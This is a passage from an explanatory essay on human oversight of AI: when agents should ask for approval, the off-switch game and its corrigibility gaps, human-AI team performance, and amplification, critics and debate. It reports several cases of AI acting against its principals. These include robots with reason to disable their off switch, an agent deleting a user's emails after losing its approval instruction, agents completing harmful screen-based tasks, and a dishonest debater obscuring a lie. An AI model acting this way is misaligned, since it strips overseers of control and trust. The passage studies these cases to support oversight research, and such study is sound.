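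To see how this affects people, Pesenti and the others had 226 participants sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly identified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. This is surprising, because inattentive people might be expected to miss the rare kind, not the common one. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a rough balance, so after a long run of the same answer they start to doubt themselves and switch wrongly. A deferral system that sends people mostly one kind of case can therefore make them less accurate than it assumes. Warning people that the mixture may be lopsided might help, but the study did not test this.

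### Whether a model knows its own error rate

Language models that work as agents usually have no separately trained mechanism for deferring to a person, so they have to estimate how likely they are to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. To separate a model's caution from its ability to estimate its own accuracy, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases.

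The models differed widely in caution, even within one family. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano did so only at 91 per cent. Without the hint about accuracy, the models acted as if they were right between 76 and 97 per cent of the time, but their actual accuracy averaged between 75 and 80 per cent. None of the eight is a leading model today, but neither size nor design predicted how a model would behave, which suggests that developers need to measure each new one.

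Further training taught one small model to apply the cost rule, but not to judge how often it was wrong, which is harder. The model practised on worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost of a mistake. With the accuracy figure still in the prompts, it then made the right choice almost every time, including on a type of decision it had not practised. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84 per cent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test in which routing by confidence added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, partly because the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

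### The off-switch game

So far, the system's only reason not to ask has been the burden of asking. A system pursuing a goal might also avoid asking because the person could stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied when a robot would leave its own off switch working. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. It tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure of U, the plan's value to them.

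Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth the average of U, E[U], which is 6 − 4 = 2. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human is a perfect judge, the human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, because the human prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

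This holds generally, because max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0. If the human judges perfectly, waiting never leaves the robot worse off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and if there is any chance that the human will stop a good plan, it does better to disable the switch.

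Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human judges the plan correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability q, which adds 0.6 × q × 10 = 6q to the expected value of asking. A bad plan goes ahead with probability 1 − q, which adds −4 × (1 − q). Asking is therefore worth 10q − 4, which is more than the 2 from acting at once only if q is above 0.6.

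That figure equals the robot's own chance of being right if it acts. If the robot were 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, the human would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. So this version of the game is the cost rule with the cost of asking set to zero. If asking cost 1, a robot with the original beliefs would need q to be above 0.7.

The robot thus becomes less willing to be corrected as its doubt shrinks, whether because it has learned more or because it is merely overconfident. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a designer can't simply make the robot doubtful about everything to keep it correctable, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also warn that the human is the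 robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, look up what it needs and then decide for itself.

Later papers found more gaps. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives examples where a programming error in the robot's model of human values removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) argues that an AI might not value learning at all, or might not be sure that watching people would teach it what they really prefer.

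Deferring can also be wasteful when the two sides know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system is worth +3 on the old one and +5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system (−5), while old code merely fails on the new one (−1).

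If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which is worth (5 − 1)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant should sometimes act without asking even when it fully shares the user's aims and the user is perfectly rational.

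It would be better still for the assistant to say which code it has. The user would then approve only the two matching combinations, worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2 on average, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can safely leave every decision to the user if it can pass on everything it has observed. Partial messages don't guarantee this, and in some cases they make the best policy less deferential. For a person to stay in charge of a better-informed AI, the AI's requests for approval have to include what it knows.

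*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the game to a long series of decisions. At each step the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or looks more closely. If the two sides' rewards fit together in a particular way, and being asked is a burden, any move towards autonomy that benefits the AI cannot harm the human. The paper treats these conditions as design requirements. In its experiments, two language models playing the AI and the human learned to concentrate the questions on risky steps, and safety violations fell. The human cannot intervene unless the AI asks, so safety depends entirely on the AI's willingness to ask.

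### When obedience costs value

An AI that has watched someone for a long time may know more about their preferences than a single order reveals. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot follows every order, while another works out the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does what best fits those preferences.

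The obedient robot can never do better than the person's own decisions. If the other robot's model of the person is sound, it does at least as well on average, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. The more mistakes the person makes, the more this robot eventually gains, though it learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Imagine a shopping assistant that considers price and delivery time but not allergies. Its owner keeps ordering the more expensive of two similar cakes because the cheaper one contains nuts. The assistant treats these orders as mistakes and buys the cheaper cake. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots that also considered irrelevant features were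 more obedient than necessary but still did better than the obedient one.

Misjudging how often the person makes mistakes turned out to matter less. A robot that picks the preferences that best fit the person's orders takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, at least if the person's mistakes follow the pattern in the model. This is not guaranteed for a robot that also relies on prior beliefs about the person.

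Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a robot's model of human values is missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and records how often it would have obeyed a first order based on its own reading of that order. A robot with a good model should nearly always have obeyed, so if the record shows otherwise, it should keep obeying after the trial. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this removed much of the damage from missing features and did little harm when nothing was missing. The check is a practical way to apply the advice that an AI should earn its autonomy, though real human values have far more features than the ten in these simulations.

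### Schulman's leash

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggests building capable AI systems so that they must ask for human approval before any consequential action. This rule, which Schulman calls a leash, relies less on the AI's estimate of its own reliability. It is meant to keep people in control even if alignment succeeds, because Schulman, like Dean Ball, sees strong economic incentives to let AI run companies.

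To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its costs and benefits, not just click "Okay". The AI might therefore need to teach them the background and even quiz them. This answers the worry about people who approve without looking, and it passes the AI's knowledge to the person, as in the file-deletion example.

A quiz makes asking more costly but should improve the person's answer. Suppose it raises the cost of asking from 20 to 60 and cuts the person's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent. If a mistake costs 1,000, a quick question and a quiz both have an expected total cost of 70. If a mistake costs 10,000, the expected total is 520 for the quick question and 160 for the quiz. That is a good reason to reserve quizzes for consequential actions, although nobody knows how much they would improve people's decisions.

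Schulman concedes the idea is deeply flawed. There would be strong pressure to drop the rule because it slows things down. Schulman thinks the most serious problem is that regulators, once involved, would face pressure to stop AI from doing things it should be allowed to do. Schulman's example is the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. A rule meant to keep people in control could end up protecting jobs and losing many of AI's benefits.

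Another difficulty is that the model itself would enforce the limit. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. The agents refused requests when the harm was stated outright, but often went ahead when the harm was apparent only from the screen. On tasks where the agent had to pass through a page showing the decisive fact, one DeepSeek model confirmed the harmful action in 39 to 87 per cent of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents did not reliably stop even when they recognised a harm, so they may also fail to stop when they should ask a person.

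An agent can even lose the instruction to ask. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to the director of superintelligence safety at Meta. According to the director, the agent had condensed its record of their conversation and dropped the instruction to wait for approval. Software outside the model can enforce the rule more reliably by blocking an action until it has a record of the user's consent. But the software can block only actions it can identify. If the agent deletes emails through a general-purpose command, the software may detect the command without identifying it as an email deletion.

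### Which actions count as consequential

Schulman's examples are large payments, sharing someone's login details and firing an employee. Designers of current agents mostly sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. People approve by reflex when they get too many requests, so the low-risk list has to cover enough actions to keep the number of requests down.

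*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform where agents run scientific computing jobs, gives a detailed example:

| Action | Rule under the approval setting |
|---|---|
| Reading logs and documentation | No approval |
| Editing files in the user's workflow and data folders | No approval |
| Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder | Always ask |
| Submitting a job to run | Always ask, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands |

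The third rule shows why size is a poor guide. Even a one-line change to a settings file could alter the agent's own permissions, and every later safeguard depends on those. A limit on the value of a single payment has a similar gap, because an agent could make a hundred small payments without asking. A sensible definition would count the running total and treat any change to the approval rules as consequential. Users of the platform can also choose an "autopilot" setting, under which the agent never asks for confirmation.

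An AI needs to ask less often when its actions can be reversed. If a backup cuts the loss from a mistake from 1,000 to 100, and the person still errs 5 per cent of the time and loses 20 by being interrupted, the AI should ask only when its chance of error is above 25 per cent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's work, so that they need not catch every problem in advance. It also suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. One question at that stage could prevent a series of steps that each look harmless but serve the wrong aim.

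A system also needs a definition of approval. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out rules for judging whether an agent had permission. "Go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, from that moment on. Silence does not count as permission, and neither does an enthusiastic question, an earlier approval for different work, or the agent's belief that the user "clearly wanted" the change. Under these rules, an agent may not act on predicted consent, even if the prediction is accurate.

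## Do people and AI together beat the stronger of the two?

Asking a person makes sense only if the answer improves the decision. Researchers have tested whether it does in hundreds of experiments, and their conclusions depend on what they compare the human-AI team with. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the team must also beat the AI alone. Suppose a doctor gets 60 per cent of diagnoses right, an AI gets 90 per cent, and the doctor using the AI gets 80 per cent. The AI has augmented the doctor by 20 points, but patients would have done better with the AI alone, which researchers would miss if they never tested the AI by itself.

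Some experiments mark essays, others time programmers or count correct diagnoses. To pool them, researchers convert every result to a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

g = J × (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. J corrects for small experiments, which tend to exaggerate differences on this scale. J is about 0.96 with 20 participants and almost 1 in large experiments. If unaided people average 70 marks, people with AI average 75 and the standard deviation is 10, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

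### The average result

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a self-updating meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. AI agents find and screen papers, extract the data, and follow the citations in each accepted paper to find more. By 26 October 2026 they had gone through 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. To be accepted, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and report how people performed in an experiment with and without generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

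People with generative AI outscored people alone by g = 0.53 on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. In those experiments, people and AI together scored lower on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

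The same three researchers found this pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older AI that classified or predicted things. In those experiments, teams beat people alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better partner by 0.23. The two collections of studies barely overlap, so the newer result is close to an independent replication.

The 2024 average concealed a split that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls decisive. The team beat both the people and the AI when the people were better (+0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54). A likely reason is that people who are better than the AI can take its occasional good suggestion and ignore the rest, while people who are worse have to spot the few cases where it is wrong. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that the paper describes, physicians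 using the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent.

Relative ability also mattered in the newer experiments. Teams beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger partner, but not when the person was. When the person is stronger, a team that beats the person alone has achieved synergy, because it has beaten the stronger partner. The newer experiments therefore do not clearly replicate the gain that the 2024 analysis found when the person was stronger, and that gain may be limited to an older generation of AI.

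Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results, on both measures, when people and AI divided the work. That arrangement is closer to Licklider's picture of a partnership than the usual experiment, in which a person decides whether to accept an AI's answer. But the researchers did not randomly assign teams to divide the work, so the difference may arise because tasks that are easy to divide are also easier for teams. They also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and call the findings exploratory.

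The averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because more than 90 per cent of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results were not published. Eight of the 54 experiments with a score for the AI alone were outliers, and leaving them out shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly below zero. The AI agents could also have misread papers, although a model from another company found no wrong figures in a sample of 30. Because peer review is slow, few of these experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026.

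The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. Researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores, so luck tends to inflate the score the team has to beat. A hospital would have to choose between a doctor, an AI and a team before knowing which would do best. This bias probably explains some of the teams' shortfall, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Different mistakes, and a way to spot them

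A team can beat its stronger member only if the two make different mistakes. If a person and an AI both answer every question in a quiz, and a referee picks one of the two answers each time, the highest possible score is the AI's score plus the share of questions that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. If the person answers correctly only questions that the AI also gets right, that share is zero, and even a perfect referee cannot beat the AI. To reach the highest score, the referee has to recognise the questions that only the person gets right, without knowing the answers.

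Xu and colleagues measured the possible gain from combining people with AI and how much of it a team could realise. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading of long documents and detection of deception. More than 420 people recruited online took part, and three to five of them answered each question. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. They dropped one test on which the AI scored 98.3 per cent, used some of the remaining questions to tune their methods, and kept 952 for the final comparison.

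On those 952 questions, the AI scored 68.9 per cent and the people's majority answer scored 49.9 per cent. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so someone who always picked the correct answer when either side had it would have scored about 78 per cent. If the two sides' errors had been independent, the 8.9 per cent would have been about 16 per cent, but they tended to get the same questions wrong.

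This study used a deferral rule to choose between the people's answer and the AI's. The rule takes the people's answer when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. Stricter versions also require the people to be confident, or more confident than the AI. The best rule scored 69.3 per cent. Its 0.4-point gain, mentioned earlier, is about four extra correct answers in 952, too few to distinguish from chance.

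The rules failed because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. On the deception tests, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The rules therefore left 93 to 99 per cent of questions to the AI. This was sensible, because when people and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, it was the AI about three times in four, so letting people decide every disputed question would have lowered the score by 19 points.

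This matters most for safety in the deception tests, where people did have something to add. In one test, they slightly outscored the AI, 83.3 to 81.7 per cent. They noticed attempts at social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. But the system had no way to identify whose knowledge a given case needed.

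Xu and colleagues then tried to make people more useful on the questions where the AI was least confident. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, a method called top-2 assistance. On 122 test questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7 per cent. When people's answers were combined by majority vote, they beat the AI by one question. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. This is a mild case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

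In subtask delegation, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people and assembled the final answer. This suited questions with separable parts. On 16 questions about long texts, for instance, the majority-vote score rose from 37.5 to 62.5 per cent. But delegation scored zero on all three deception tests. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI wrote subtasks about gardening advice and never asked anyone whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues describe both methods as improving people's accuracy, but in their own figures delegation lowered overall majority-vote accuracy from 35.2 to 29.5 per cent.

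Choosing better between the AI and unaided people would have achieved more than either form of help. On the same 122 questions, always making the right choice would have scored 53.3 per cent, and the best threshold rule scored 41.8 per cent. However, the participants were members of the public, and some of the questions were at graduate level. Experts might know more that the AI doesn't, but they might have less to add to a newer model.

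### Letting a second person settle disagreements

People and AI can also combine their judgements by voting, which needs no confidence scores. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person therefore backs every decision.

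Take a yes-or-no question on which the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and each person 70 per cent, with independent errors. The procedure can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

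These add up to 82.6 per cent, which beats both the AI and a majority vote of three people (78.4 per cent). Combining people with the AI also saves labour. The first person and the AI disagree on 38 per cent of cases, so an average case takes 1.38 people, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that calls a third person only to break ties.

The two people change the AI's answer only when both disagree with it. They correct a wrong answer in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 9.8 per cent of cases and overturn a right one in 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 7.2 per cent, for a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. As the AI improves, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn. If each person is right 70 per cent of the time, the gain disappears once the AI's accuracy reaches about 84.5 per cent. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the procedure would lower accuracy to 88.9 per cent.

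Independent errors are also a generous assumption. Berger and colleagues measure how alike two judges are with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their formulas give the following results for the same example, if kappa is the same between the two people as between the first person and the AI:

| Kappa | How often two people agree | Three-person majority | Person, AI and tie-breaker | AI alone |
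|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 78.4% | 82.6% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 76.8% | 80.7% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 80% |

The advantage over the AI disappears at a kappa of about 0.14, when two people agree on 64 per cent of cases instead of 58. Colleagues who trained together and look for the same signs could easily agree more often than that, and the second person then tends to repeat the first one's mistakes instead of catching them.

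Results on real data support this. Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. It beat a three-person majority in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. But it did worse than the machine alone in all six, even on rearrests, where the machine was only slightly better than people.

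An organisation that must have a person behind each decision, for legal or moral reasons, would still do better with this procedure than with people alone. It could also adjust which errors it makes by changing the threshold that turns the machine's probability into a yes or no. If a hospital sets the threshold so low that the machine labels every lesion cancerous, one doctor's suspicion is enough to flag a patient. Both doctors must agree if the threshold is so high that the machine labels none cancerous.

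More elaborate methods give extra weight to whichever judge is more reliable on a case. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2022 that such a method outperformed both people and AI alone, though it needed substantial training data. When that data is available, weighting is likely to work better than a plain vote, because it can leave most cases to a strong AI and still use a person who is unusually reliable on a few.

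### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

Most experiments give people little chance to learn which of the AI's answers to trust, because participants aren't told whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included outcome feedback, which tells participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

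Teams with feedback did slightly better than the stronger partner (g = 0.12), and teams without it did slightly worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that feedback explains the difference is tentative. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Teams that got explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the stronger partner (−0.31). With feedback, the estimate was +0.3, but it is based on only 24 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, so explanations may help mainly people who have seen how often they prove correct.

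None of the 74 studies compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the difference may come from the kinds of task on which researchers gave it. The effect of feedback also depends on what people learn from it. In three studies with detailed enough records, participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had useful signals about it. That would remove part of the shortfall, since someone who always copied the AI would match it. To outperform the AI, people would also have to learn when not to follow it, and those cases become rarer as AI improves.

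### Chess teams

Between 2005 and 2008, a series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments let players use any computer help they liked. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best programs playing alone, even though the programs were already superhuman. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, thought that skill at managing several programs could make up for being a weaker player.

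The evidence from move quality is less certain. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess program, Stockfish 4, to grade games by teams and by programs from those years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move, 85 were by teams. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the programs'.

By 2014, teams of people and programs had only a modest lead over programs playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a tournament Nickel was directing, in which 30 players chose before each round whether to play as a team with programs or let a program play alone. After 18 of 29 rounds, teams led programs by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Part of that lead was luck, because the teams had the white pieces, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. Some of it may also have come from extra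 computing power, since teams could run several computers at once. The people chose openings, steered the analysis and decided which program to trust when two gave different answers. They also lost time and made mistakes. One player settled for a level endgame because several programs rated the position as a draw, and missed a winning attack that one of those programs found after running for three minutes.

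The later evidence is thinner. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of a 2017 tournament, one participant said that the gap between the best teams and the best programs was negligible and that playing as a team was a matter of style. Another, who had played as a team, insisted that his preparation and his choice between programs had helped. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), such teams had not made sense for years because programs had become too strong. Choosing between programs had become worthwhile again because the leading ones worked on different principles, but another program now made the choice.

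*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a moving boundary between the tasks where a team gains and those where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. People still knew as much about chess as before, but the machines no longer lacked that knowledge. People's skill at choosing between machines later stopped helping for the same reason. Shoresh paired a program that imitates human players with one that learned by playing itself, and found that this simulated team still had a lot of room for synergy in principle. That suggests human-style play still contains something useful, but neither member of the team was a person.

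Chess is an extreme case, with fixed rules, complete information and a clear winner. Its lesson applies most directly where the person and the AI see the same information and the answer can be checked. In medicine, a doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in any record, and an AI won't learn it by getting better at reading scans.

### Decisions without an answer key

All these experiments needed an agreed way to score answers. A skin lesion is either cancerous or not, and if an AI outscores doctors at telling which, that is a good reason to let it make the diagnosis. But people still have to decide how many healthy patients should have an unnecessary biopsy so that doctors catch one more cancer. Data can show how many false alarms each threshold in the hybrid confirmation tree would cause, but not which threshold is right.

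Margondai and colleagues point out that "judgement" covers both setting preferences and checking output. The experiments deal almost entirely with checking, so people's poor results don't show that they are bad at deciding what they want, or that an AI would decide it better. Despite their discouraging results on people's accuracy, Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether an AI acts as people intend requires human input, particularly in unfamiliar situations where the AI cannot reliably tell what people want. Researchers could score an AI on how well it predicts a committee's verdicts, as discussed earlier, but the committee would still be deciding which answers count as correct.

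The lack of an answer key doesn't show that people do this work well, either. Someone who fixes on the AI's first suggestion in a factual quiz may do the same when the AI proposes a policy. Feedback could eventually show them their mistake in the quiz, but nobody can give them that kind of feedback on a choice of values. Researchers could at least have people record their own view before they see the AI's, then measure how far the AI's suggestion moves them.

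## Can people judge work they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm a finished grid in a minute. Researchers try to use this difference to help people supervise AI systems more capable than humans, and they use AI to make checking even easier. AI assistants can answer parts of a question, point out flaws in a piece of work, or argue against each other before a human judge. These methods are all forms of amplification, and each depends on the person having some skill.

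### Splitting the question

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed a method now called iterated amplification. A person starts with a weak AI model and a question that neither can answer alone. The person splits the question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the model, and combines the replies. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team by producing the combined answer directly from the original question. In the next round, the person uses copies of the new model to work on harder questions.

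An auditor who can add only two figures at a time could train a model to total a large pile of invoices, starting with a model that can only read the amount on one invoice. In the first round, two copies of the model read one invoice each and the auditor adds the amounts. After training on many such answers, the new model can total two invoices by itself. In the second round, the auditor splits four invoices into two pairs, asks a copy of the new model to total each pair, and adds the results. The next model can total four invoices, the one after that eight, and the tenth 1,024, while the auditor still adds only two figures at a time.

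Errors can build up. A total for 1,024 invoices depends on 1,023 additions. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99 to the power of 1,023, or about 0.003 per cent. The auditor can guard against this by putting each question to three copies of the model and taking the majority answer. If the copies made mistakes independently, that would cut the error rate to about 0.03 per cent per addition and raise the chance of a correct total to about 74 per cent. But copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and the next round of training would pass a shared mistake on to later models.

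Some questions are also hard to split. Suppose a supplier cheats the company by billing for the same work under two names. No single invoice shows this. Comparing every pair might, but 1,024 invoices make 523,776 pairs, and a scheme spread over ten invoices could still go undetected. A defender of amplification can reply that the auditor should split the question differently, for instance by first asking what sorts of fraud are common and then searching for each. That may work, but the person then has the hard job of choosing the questions. Xu and colleagues' subtask method failed on every deception test, but they also mention an early success from 2021, when researchers used human feedback to train a model that summarised whole books piece by piece.

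*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested an improved subtask method, in which the model had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question. In all, 416 raters judged 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Committees of three were right 62.5 per cent of the time unaided and 64.5 per cent with the subtasks. But on the items that the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On one of the eight tests, the model filled in 96 per cent of the subtask answers itself, so people mostly reviewed its work. The comparison can't establish that the subtasks caused the drop. Still, supervisors are there to catch the AI's mistakes, so the loss on those items matters more than the average gain of two points.

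### Showing flaws, or only the evidence

An AI critic reads work and lists possible flaws. A programmer might miss an error in 1,000 lines of code but confirm it in seconds once a critic points to the line. This approach assumes that people can recognise real flaws and dismiss invented ones. Dismissing invented flaws may be harder, because a critic that finds more real flaws also tends to invent more.

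*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of such methods as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI introduced in 2024, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

Jain and colleagues studied which parts of an AI's work to show people. They built a model that checks whether a sentence is true by splitting it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, the model was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people recruited online was right 80.6 per cent. Unlike the AI's confidence in Xu and colleagues' study, this model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people scored 71.3 per cent and the model 60.5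 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. People who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, with no clear gain overall. People who saw only search results and quotations improved by 8 percentage points where the model was right and did about as well as before where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system scored 91.3 per cent, a clear case of synergy.

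By a later round, people from the same pool had improved with practice. Their individual accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the quotations no longer helped them. Seeing the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. Having unaided people judge the sentences on which the AI had low confidence was still more accurate than using the AI alone, so withholding the AI's verdict looks like sound advice. But these raters were checking facts they could look up for themselves, so the result is a weaker guide to work that is beyond them.

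### Overseers who expect the AI to be right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. People who supervise an AI usually believe that it is competent, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how this belief affects their judgement. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could consult a GPT-3.5 chatbot whose own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the chatbot, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always copying its answer. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy, but it seemed to help on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

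The other study gave people much more time. A group of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right three times in four, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73 per cent, and those without it scored 74 per cent. After about 1,700 hours of research in total, the freelancers had done no better than if they had copied the model's answers. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

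These were simple methods and old models, so better designs might succeed. But Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and unaided people. On factual questions, people who questioned the chatbot at greater length were less likely to be right. The best strategy may simply have been to answer the questions they could and defer to the chatbot on the rest, which stops working once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

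### Two AIs and a judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. Suppose one AI states a total for the auditor's 1,024 invoices and the other says it is wrong. The first must then state a total for each half of the pile. If the overall total is false and the two halves add up to it, at least one half's total must be false too, and an honest opponent points to it. The first AI has to split that half again, and after ten splits the dispute is about one invoice, which the auditor can read. The auditor has checked ten additions and one invoice instead of relying on 1,023 additions, and if the first AI lied about the total, it has also had to make a false claim that the auditor can check directly.

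This works if the honest AI can find the false half and the judge follows the evidence. But a dishonest AI may be able to build an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the faulty step, even knowing the conclusion is wrong. In 2025, theorists proposed a version of debate meant to limit such arguments. Experiments can test whether human judges follow the evidence.

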